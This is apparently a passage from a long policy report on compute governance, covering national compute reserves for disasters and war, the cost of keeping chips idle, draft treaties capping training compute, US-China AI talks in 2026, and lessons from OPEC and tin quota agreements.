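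The reserve has since progressed to a pilot office, whose members include the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. NITRD's page about the pilot lists a March 2025 workshop and a December 2024 report on a tabletop exercise. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (Cohen and Patel, 2025) describes the exercise as a discussion of how to allocate federal computing in two hypothetical disasters. Experts could practise those decisions, but they could not find out how long a real data centre takes to switch to disaster work.

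### The wartime version

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank that studies technology and rivalry with China, wants a reserve of computing power for the military. Its analyst Andreas Theodoropoulos proposes that the Pentagon negotiate access to commercial data centres in peacetime, have them secured and certified, and convert them to classified work in a war. His evidence comes from the war with Iran that began in February 2026, in which US forces used Maven, an AI system that helps select targets. During the first 38 days, classified workloads rose 89% in one month. Daily token use rose 4,425%, to a peak of 20 billion.

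An increase of 4,425% is about 45-fold, so the military had been using only some 440 million tokens a day. The peak was small by commercial standards too. OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily requests in 2025 would have come to nearly 1.9 trillion tokens at 750 tokens each, almost 100 times as many. A token from a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 10¹² FLOP, so the military's peak comes to:

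20 billion × 10¹² = 2 × 10²² FLOP a day.

About 350 H100s could supply that at a third of their rated speed. If they ran ten times less efficiently, 3,500 would do.

The United States had millions of chips, so the wartime surge could not have exhausted them, but the military can run short of chips cleared for classified work. Theodoropoulos expects a war with China to demand far more compute than the Pentagon has planned for, and the retired general quoted in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) calls a wartime shortage "catastrophic". They may well be right, since a larger war would bring more users and more retraining of models. But the figures from Iran support certifying sites in advance more than they support building a large stockpile.

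Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, argued in The Hill in April against stockpiling chips, in an article reproduced by QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). She warns that the military would spend enormous sums on chips that sit idle between crises, would compete for them with commercial buyers, and might still have too few against China. She proposes instead that the military run classified work in commercial data centres during predefined emergencies, with software that keeps the data separate and erases it afterwards.

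Google already protects some sensitive but unclassified government data with software controls. The rules forbid this for classified work, and commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll accepts that software can fail but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military could retrain a critical model in days instead of weeks.

Her argument about idle chips is stronger, but her plan would loosen security just when an enemy had the most reason to breach it. Theodoropoulos's sites would already be secure when war began, but someone would have to pay for guards and vetted staff until then, and the sites could not hold more than the Pentagon had certified.

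### Borrowing the airlines' bargain

Carroll and Theodoropoulos take the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as their model. Since the early 1950s, American airlines have pledged aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies, and in return they can compete for its peacetime transport business. The Pentagon calls up the aircraft in stages, according to the size of the crisis. It called them up for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

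The Space Force has tried to adapt the scheme to commercial satellites. In *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*, Davenport thinks the lessons of the air fleet will make companies more willing to join. According to Defense Daily's *Guaranteed Revenue Stream Among Ideas for CASR*, the government insures called-up aircraft and ships against war risks, and the Space Force has considered compensating satellite companies for lost revenue.

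Data-centre owners would probably want both kinds of protection. If a provider cut off its customers for six months, many would not come back, and some might sue. A data centre doing military work might also be attacked. The reward of peacetime business would appeal more to smaller cloud companies than to a hyperscaler, which has more customers than it can serve.

A contract would also need to specify whose work stops. Research and training can be paused, and they took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a government could draw substantial capacity from AI developers without interrupting services that hospitals, banks or network defenders depend on. The developers would fall behind foreign competitors during the emergency. Such an agreement would give the government computing capacity rather than the money it would receive from a futures contract.

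### Why 90 days of oil has no equivalent

The International Energy Agency requires each member to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year, so a country that imported a net 1 million barrels a day must hold at least 90 million barrels. Its government can store the oil itself or make companies store it. Net exporters have no minimum.

When the agency's governing board agrees to act in an emergency, members release oil roughly in proportion to how much they consume. They can sell government stocks or lower the minimum stocks that companies must hold, so the companies can sell some of theirs. During the Iran war in 2026, members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the total of their two releases in 2022. The United States promised 43% of the 2026 release.

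It makes little sense to measure a compute reserve in days of supply, because chip-hours can't be stored. The measure works for oil because 90 days of cover takes three times as much oil as 30. But a country that rents 20,000 H100s from foreign data centres and wants 90 days of protection against losing them needs 20,000 chips at home that are ready to run. It would need the same number for one day of protection or for three years.

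The country could apply the rule to its chip imports instead. If it bought 100,000 chips a year, it would keep about 25,000 in a warehouse. In an embargo, its data centres would keep running anyway, and the stored chips would let it expand them for another three months, so it would have done better to install the chips when they arrived.

A reserve rule for compute should state how much demand the reserve could meet and how soon it could start. A government that worries about losing foreign suppliers could require a minimum share of the compute used in the country to be located there. If companies there used 100,000 H100s and rented 80,000 of them abroad, a 50% minimum would mean moving 30,000 home.

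Allies could pool reserves of computing power more easily than they pool oil, since a data centre in Japan can serve a ministry in Poland within minutes. But Poland would have to trust Japan to protect its data and keep the connection open.

### What a bank-style ratio would count

Under a reserve requirement, a bank must keep a fraction of its deposits as cash or in an account at the central bank. At 10%, a bank with $100 million in deposits must keep $10 million. The US Federal Reserve cut its requirement to zero in March 2020, but China's central bank still raises and lowers its ratio to influence lending.

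Banks can manage with small reserves because depositors rarely all want their money at once, and because a central bank can create more money and lend it in a panic. No authority can create chips at short notice, so a compute reserve would have to cover all the emergency demand the government expected.

Rigid requirements also prevent reserves from being used when they are needed. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrates this with a story about a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds a taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule says that a taxi must always be at the station. A compute ratio would need a clear rule for when companies may fall below it, and somebody with the authority to apply that rule quickly.

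Suppose a government required an operator with 1 million H100-equivalents to keep 10% available. The operator could meet the requirement on paper in several ways that would help little in a crisis:

- It could assign its oldest chips. Newer chips do far more inference for the same arithmetic, so the oldest 10% of the fleet's arithmetic might supply much less than 10% of its useful inference.
- It could count the spare capacity that it already keeps for maintenance and busy periods. In an emergency its own customers might need that capacity too.
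- It could pledge one data centre to two governments, the one where its headquarters are and the one where the building stands.

The regulator could prevent most of this by requiring reserve chips to match the average age of the fleet and by running unannounced call-up tests. It would also have to let companies use the chips until they are called up. A strict ratio that kept 100,000 H100-equivalents idle would waste about as much compute as a sizeable AI developer uses.

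US rules and bills contain several percentages and priorities for chips, but no reserve ratio. The 50% limit in the H200 rule ties exports to American sales but does not hold any capacity in reserve. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers first, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, before selling the chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo.

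The Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence policy bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final law that December. A month later, BIS included a weaker form of the idea in the H200 rule, under which exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Giving American companies priority would have helped them get chips sooner, and they would have started using those chips immediately. There would have been more chips in the country, but the government would have had no right to call on them.

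### The cost of keeping chips idle

At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a reserve of 10,000 would cost $500 million to build. Leading chips drop out of frontier training after about four years. If the government replaced the whole reserve on that schedule, it would pay:

$500 million ÷ 4 = $125 million a year.

That is $1.43 per chip for every hour it is kept ready. The figure leaves out interest, guards and staff, but it overstates the cost of the buildings by assuming they wear out as fast as the chips.

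The government could recover much of the cost by renting the chips out on interruptible terms, which already let cloud providers take capacity back within minutes. The newest chips rented for a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026, or roughly $2.40 per H100-equivalent if each does the work of 2.3 H100s. Chips of the H100's age rented for $1.60. A new chip might therefore earn an average of about $2.00 an hour per H100-equivalent over four years.

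If customers paid 30% less for interruptible capacity and used it 80% of the time, each chip would earn $1.40 an hour for 7,008 hours a year. The 10,000 chips would bring in $98 million and, at $80 per megawatt-hour, use about $9 million of electricity. This would reduce the net cost of the reserve to $36 million.

Alternatively, a company could own the chips and rent them out on interruptible terms in exchange for a yearly fee. The fee would have to replace the 60 cents an hour the company gives up, or $42 million in total.

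| Arrangement for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Yearly cost | Extra cost of a 30-day call-up |
|---|---|---|
| Government owns them and leaves them idle | $125 million | $1 million in electricity |
| Government owns them and rents them out | $36 million | $8 million in lost rent |
| Company owns them and government pays a fee | $42 million | $14 million in rent at $2.00 an hour |

Renting out the chips reduces the cost by about two-thirds, whoever owns them. The small difference between the last two rows depends on the assumptions. If rents averaged only $1.60, the government's net cost as an owner would rise to $55 million, while the company's fee would fall to $34 million. A government that owned the chips would bear the risk of falling rents and have to run a cloud business.

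Keeping chips idle would be even harder to justify during a shortage. CNAS (2026) reports that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding limit on how fast AI companies can expand, even though five of the largest planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. If factories can't make more chips, any that a government holds in reserve will reduce the supply available to companies and laboratories.

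The serious drawback of rented chips is that customers attracted by the 30% discount might accept interruptions in ordinary times but not in a national emergency. A company fighting off a cyberattack, for example, would want its chips just when the government recalled them. The contract also has to fix the call-up price in advance, because rents could double in a crisis, and penalise an owner who fails to deliver.

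### What a reserve would protect against

A reserve is most useful in a short surge. With 10,000 H100s, the US military could have handled its peak token use in the Iran war nearly three times over, even at the low efficiency assumed above. It could also have adapted existing models to new conditions. In 30 days at a third of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around 3% of what Grok 4's training took, which is too little to train a frontier model from scratch during a crisis.

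If Taiwan were blockaded, new chips would stop arriving but existing ones would keep working, and a country could use a reserve of spares to replace those that failed. If 5% of chips failed each year, 10,000 spares would keep a fleet of 200,000 at full size for a year. The country's computing capacity would still stop growing, as would that of nearly everyone else who depends on TSMC. A government that suddenly bought many more spares than it needed might appear to be preparing for war.

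Domestic reserves would help a country whose foreign cloud provider closed its account, if it also had the models and the staff to run them. They would not help during an electricity grid failure unless the site had its own power supply. A reserve of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 16 megawatts, and batteries and diesel generators can usually power a data centre for hours or days. Stanley says the Pentagon's national centres would be beside new power plants on military bases.

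An enemy can also destroy the building. Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. If a government keeps its whole reserve in one site, an enemy has only one target to hit. Call-up contracts with 20 commercial sites would spread the risk, and work could move between them as long as the network still worked. But under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target when armed forces use it, so the sites' other customers would also be at risk.

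Age is the slowest threat to a reserve. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a reserve equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would equal 0.4% of a quarter's sales a year later and 0.06% after three years. Older chips can also be unsuitable for new models, however many there are. In 2026 the American spy agencies had classified data centres full of chips that could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT. A call-up contract could avoid this by specifying a maximum age for the chips, which the owner would be replacing for its own customers anyway. A government with its own fleet would need its legislature to fund new chips every few years, even if there had been no emergency.

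## Treaties that would set ceilings on compute

No state has agreed to limit how much compute may go into training an AI model. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would set such a limit, usually by capping the compute used in a single training run, and two of the drafts are full legal texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to control it.

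### Miotti's global cap

Miotti's proposed treaty would require members to prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The prohibition would cover possession and use as well as development, so companies would have to withdraw models they already sell. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The members would enforce the treaty themselves at first. They would report where their large collections of chips are and negotiate "in good faith" to create an international agency. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. The agency could later lift the ceiling if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

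Miotti's proposed treaty would enter into force after two ratifications. Iceland and New Zealand could therefore bring it into force by themselves, without affecting the world's largest training runs. The treaty sets no penalties or trade restrictions for states that stay out. A member could withdraw on six months' notice, and keep its chips, if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

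### MIRI's agreement, led by the United States and China

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China, the two states whose participation matters most, would form an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could make some of them council members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

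Developers would need approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to show the technical body their code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before training began. Only methods on an approved list would be allowed. The technical body could exempt some larger runs, for example in medicine or self-driving cars. Existing models could stay in use whatever their size, but nobody could put more than 10²³ FLOP into training them further.

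The agreement would also require members to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, supervised sites within 120 days. Private owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. The council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth.

| | Miotti | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| First parties | Any two states that ratify | United States and China |
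| New training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exemptions |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Banned | Allowed, with little further training |
| Administrator | Members, until they agree on an agency | Technical body under a US-Chinese council |
| Non-members | No special rules | Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them |
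| Leaving | Six months' notice | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large clusters |

MIRI's proposed agreement would also let members act against any state, member or not, that was trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions would normally come first, and military strikes on data centres would be a last resort.

The exit terms are the hardest part to believe. If the United States decided to leave, it would have to give up or disable millions of chips just when it had concluded it needed them. MIRI acknowledges the problem and cites North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but few leaders would give a rival that power over their economy.

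### A treaty whose limits depend on the risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would let developers cross its compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

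Governments would find this easier to accept than a ban, since they would give up nothing unless the institutes found a danger. But the institutes would have to rely on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well and still give little help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

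Righetti assumes that governments will bear the burden of proving that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to prove that it is safe. This choice could matter a great deal between rival states. If American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a Chinese model, each side would suspect the other of judging in its own interest. A ceiling set at a fixed number of FLOP leaves less room for such disputes.

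The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives another reason for preferring a fixed number. It argues that developers can estimate the FLOP before they start training a model, but learn what the model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain.

### Why the thresholds differ so much

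The thresholds in treaty drafts and national laws range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list those proposed by Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and the campaign group PauseAI, and those in the EU, Biden and California measures. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Congress in September 2026.

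| Proposal or law | FLOP | What applies above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | Regulation | Proposal |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban | |
| MIRI | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban | |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train | Proposal |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Regulation | Proposal |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation | Proposal |
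| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for developers | In force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause until a new department sets safety rules | In committee |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Reporting | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Safety duties | Vetoed |

Much of the range in proposed thresholds comes from comparing different obligations. Miotti's two thresholds are a thousandfold apart because one triggers regulation and the other triggers a ban. The thresholds in the three treaty bans differ only 25-fold. A government that wants reports on the few largest models will set a threshold near the frontier, while someone trying to stop a dangerous model before it exists will set one well below it.

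The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admits that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. It chose a low ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for that reason, and because it expected a treaty to take another year or two to come into effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what took three to nine times as much compute when MIRI was writing. Violations of a higher ceiling would be easier to detect, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000, but MIRI gave this less weight. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded MIRI's ceiling, and a run at the ceiling would cost only around a million dollars.

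Even the two ceilings of 10²⁴ FLOP differ, because the proposals count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. MIRI counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If negotiators converted by bit length, Miotti's ceiling would be twice MIRI's.

### How the run ceiling and the cluster limit fit together

The time a training run takes depends on its size and on the machine:

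time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips sustain. Suppose somebody trains a model on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unsupervised, at 40% utilisation. On 16-bit numbers, each H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so a run at the ceiling would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

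The same cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. People with small clusters could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would take them longer than the roughly four years that leading chips stay in use at the frontier. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the ceiling on training runs in 29 days, so MIRI cannot rely on that ceiling alone. It cannot rely on a cluster limit alone either, because the large supervised sites could then train models of any size.

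The safety margin shrinks when chips use fewer bits per number. MIRI estimates that the training would take two years, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. A developer who managed to train with 4-bit numbers, on newer chips with the same total processing performance as 16 H100s, could finish in about one year.

Somebody could also link 100 clusters of 16 chips over the internet and, if the connections were good enough, reach the ceiling in 18 days. Those chips would count as one cluster under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) definition because they would be working together, but inspectors would have to find them first. MIRI concedes that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably can't be reliably monitored.

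### Ceilings, national shares and guaranteed supply

A run ceiling limits the size of each model but not how much compute a country has. With a million H100s, about what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, a country could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. It could train thousands of such models a year if the inspectors approved them, and it could use the rest of its chips to run existing models.

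An agreement on national shares would instead fix each country's portion of the world's compute and let it use that portion as it liked. The United States might hold 70%, for example, and China 15%. A country with a million H100s could then put about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP into a single model in a year, some 25 times as much as Grok 4 took. Both countries could also double their chips every year without changing the ratio. Shares might reassure a state that fears falling behind, but they would do little to reduce the danger that worries MIRI. Negotiators would also have to agree on China's present share, for which there are competing estimates. The abandoned US caps for middle-tier countries worked somewhat like national allocations, except that one supplier set them without negotiating.

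In a third kind of agreement, the seller would guarantee a supply of chips or rented capacity, perhaps in return for inspections. MIRI's agreement includes a weak version of this. Members would have to give 14 days' notice of chip sales to each other, and the technical body would normally approve them. But no company would have to sell, and exports of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

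Even this weak promise would be a large concession by the United States. It would find it hard to defend its ratio for H200 exports and its limit on capacity rented to Chinese companies in an agreement that favours chip sales to China. That concession might persuade Beijing to join. Bilge's joint laboratory is a different way of sharing, in which states would together develop models that none could train alone.

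### Objections and the authors' replies

A ceiling on training runs would preserve some existing advantages. Under MIRI's terms, a company that had already trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could keep selling it, while a newcomer could train with only a five-hundredth as much compute. American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether an Indian or French company could do a medium-sized training run, and India and France would have no equivalent power unless they joined the council.

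MIRI replies that the two powers' influence in the council reflects their influence in AI, and that other members would gain security and access to chips. It also acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. These answers might satisfy China, which would no longer have to catch up, but they offer less to countries that hope to build their own AI industry. Miotti's ban on existing models would treat newcomers more equally, but governments and companies would have to give up systems they already depend on.

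A fixed ceiling would also become less effective as algorithms improved, so Miotti proposes lowering the threshold over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold for the ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP, the level at which Miotti's regulation starts, in a little over six years.

MIRI would ban research that reduces the compute AI needs. Otherwise, it argues, the cluster size at which monitoring begins would have to fall by two-thirds every year, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Sudden advances would be worse, because inspectors would have no time to adjust. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

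MIRI thinks a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protection. But MIRI acknowledges that a few researchers with common hardware could work on a new method almost anywhere. The ban would therefore probably slow progress rather than stop it.

Inference is another weak point. MIRI left it largely unrestricted because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That judgement soon looked outdated. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If existing models can do that work,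 a ceiling on training leaves much of the danger in place. MIRI had warned that a late agreement would also need to control inference, with much more intrusive inspections.

The most obvious objection is that governments do not want such a treaty. MIRI agrees that the political will did not exist in mid-2025, but believes it would appear if leaders understood the risk of extinction. It proposes starting with easier steps and tightening the rules as support grows.

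Support has grown somewhat. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. The Sanders and Casar bill also calls for international agreements against superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). But the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Amodei wants AI progress to slow down but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. MIRI would answer that a treaty with China would remove much of that fear, but only if each side could trust the inspections.

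### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026, but none of the commitments they have announced would limit compute. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that after Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as their first on AI under the Trump administration.

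When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

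Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and keeping humans in command. This overlaps with the first steps MIRI recommends, which include hotlines and work with China on standards for testing models. MIRI also wants governments to tell each other where their large data centres are, but neither the US nor China has announced plans to do that.

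Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an understanding that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Bessent added that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

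Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. They could be anything from shared testing methods to a limit on training, though nothing said so far suggests a limit.

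The two governments are still moving apart on chips. The US Commerce Department issued its limit on rented capacity three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Trump said the next day that he wanted to sell China only older chips. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

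## What earlier quota agreements between states achieved

Governments have never limited compute by treaty, but they have agreed to limit oil, tin and battleships, and have set up a shared reserve of nuclear fuel so that countries would not have to make their own. The limits worked best when members could count what they were limiting, a few states controlled nearly all of it, technology changed slowly and somebody was willing to pay for enforcement. Compute clearly meets only one of these conditions, the small number of suppliers.

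| | Unit | Control of supply | Pace of technical change | Who paid to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC quotas | Barrels a day | 35% of world output in 2025 | Slow | Saudi Arabia, at times |
| Tin agreement | Tonnes | Most exporters, but not Brazil | Slow | Member states, then banks |
| Naval treaty | Tons of warship | The five main navies | Battleships served 20 years | Each navy scrapped its own ships |
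| Nuclear fuel bank | Tonnes of uranium | A reserve owned by an international agency | Slow | Donors |
| Compute | Several rival units | One dominant chip fabricator | Leading chips last about four years at the frontier | Nobody yet |

### OPEC: quotas that members rarely obey

OPEC has given its members production quotas since 1982. It decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. *OPEC Theater* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2023) describes the method of setting quotas as opaque, but a member's quota seems to depend partly on how much it could produce. Members therefore have a reason to exaggerate their capacity or to build more.

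In November 2025 the wider OPEC+ group, which includes Russia, tried to settle the matter by having a US consulting firm measure how much most members could sustainably produce and basing the 2027 quotas on the results, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The consultants' preliminary figure for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called that too low and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. Kazakhstan disputed its own figure. On 29 November 2026 the group put off the decision, probably until June, as Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*.

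The United Arab Emirates had already left OPEC and OPEC+ in May. It could have produced 4.2 million barrels a day in 2025 but produced 3.4 million, according to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026). Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE’s exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026) reports that the country plans to reach 5 million barrels a day by 2027. Without the Emirates, OPEC's share of world output in 2025 would have been 31% instead of 35%.

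A quota is hardest on a member that is expanding quickly, as nearly every country with large AI data centres is. If a compute agreement based national shares on installed capacity, governments would rush to buy chips before the count. They would also have to repeat Iraq's argument every year or two, because their stocks of chips are growing fast.

OPEC members usually exceed their quotas. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan compared quotas with US government estimates of production from 1982 to 2009. The nine main members together produced more than their quotas allowed in 96% of months, by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Another researcher, using much the same data for a different period, put the average excess at only 4%. Kemp and Van Doren looked at members individually and found that the average member was over its quota in 77% of months between 1993 and 2007.

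Their figure for 2017 to 2022 is better, at 43%, but demand for oil collapsed in the pandemic, and several members had quotas larger than they could fill. The six countries whose quotas were usually below their capacity still broke them 66% of the time. Many members again have quotas larger than they can fill. Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027* (2026) cites a forecast that 17 OPEC+ countries will produce 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against a combined target of 34.45 million.

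A quota could hold production down even if every member exceeded it a little. Colgan tested this by comparing how fast 42 countries used up their reserves. OPEC members used theirs more slowly than others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan accounted for reserves per person, investment risks and other factors. Even if OPEC caused all of the remaining difference, members other than Saudi Arabia would have been holding back only about 2% of the world's oil in 2009. The evidence suggests that most members produce about as much as they would anyway, though Colgan's method can't rule out a small effect and some economists still think OPEC influences prices.

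### What Saudi Arabia does for discipline

Saudi Arabia is the partial exception. From 2003 to 2022 it held about 75% of OPEC's spare capacity, so it could cut or raise output more than anyone else. The Reuters columnist John Kemp recounts that in March 1983 OPEC gave it no quota and made it the "swing producer", to supply whatever the market still needed after the other members had sold their share. The other members cheated on their quotas, producers outside OPEC kept expanding, and by 1985 Saudi output had fallen by more than 60% from its 1979 level.

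Saudi Arabia then stopped holding down its own output to let other producers sell more. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) shows that OPEC's output rose by about a quarter between August 1985 and mid-1986, and that more than half of the increase came from Saudi Arabia. The price fell to about $12 a barrel. Saudi revenue fell only slightly, because the extra sales nearly made up for the lower price, while OPEC's total revenue dropped sharply. *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards* (Griffin and Neilson, 1994) concludes that Saudi Arabia afterwards seems to have tolerated small quota violations and punished large ones by overproducing in return.

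OPEC+ has also asked members that exceeded their quotas to compensate by producing less later. In 2021, these members had until the end of September to cut output below their quotas by as much as they had overproduced. S&P Global (2021) found in May that they had made little progress and that the total excess had grown.

The United States has a larger share of the world's compute than Saudi Arabia has of its oil, but it would have more difficulty playing Saudi Arabia's role in a quota agreement. Saudi Arabia can later sell the oil it leaves in the ground, whereas unused chip-hours are lost. Saudi Arabia can also punish countries that exceed their quotas by flooding the market to lower the price, but if the United States answered a forbidden Chinese training run with a larger one of its own, it would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty by creating a second dangerous model.

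The United States could punish a country that violated a quota by cutting off its supply of chips, whereas Saudi Arabia can't cut off another producer's oil. The threat depends on the violator having no other supplier. China has no comparable hold over American chip supplies, though it could restrict mineral exports.

How much cheating an agreement can survive depends on what it limits. If two countries agreed to hold compute in a fixed proportion, it would matter little if one exceeded its share by 10%, because estimates of China's holdings already differ by more than that. But under a ban on training superintelligence, a single violation could cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

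### Tin: a price band that ran out of money

The International Tin Agreement, which began in 1956, included countries that bought tin as well as countries that mined it. Its council tried to keep the price within a band by limiting members' exports and by trading from a buffer stock, a store of metal and cash initially worth 25,000 tonnes of tin. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, gives the first band as £640 to £880 a tonne and explains how the manager had to trade:

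| Price per tonne | What the buffer stock's manager did |
|---|---|
| £640 or less | Had to buy |
| £640 to £720 | Could buy to steady the price |
| £720 to £800 | Normally did nothing |
| £800 to £880 | Could sell to steady the price |
| £880 or more | Had to sell |

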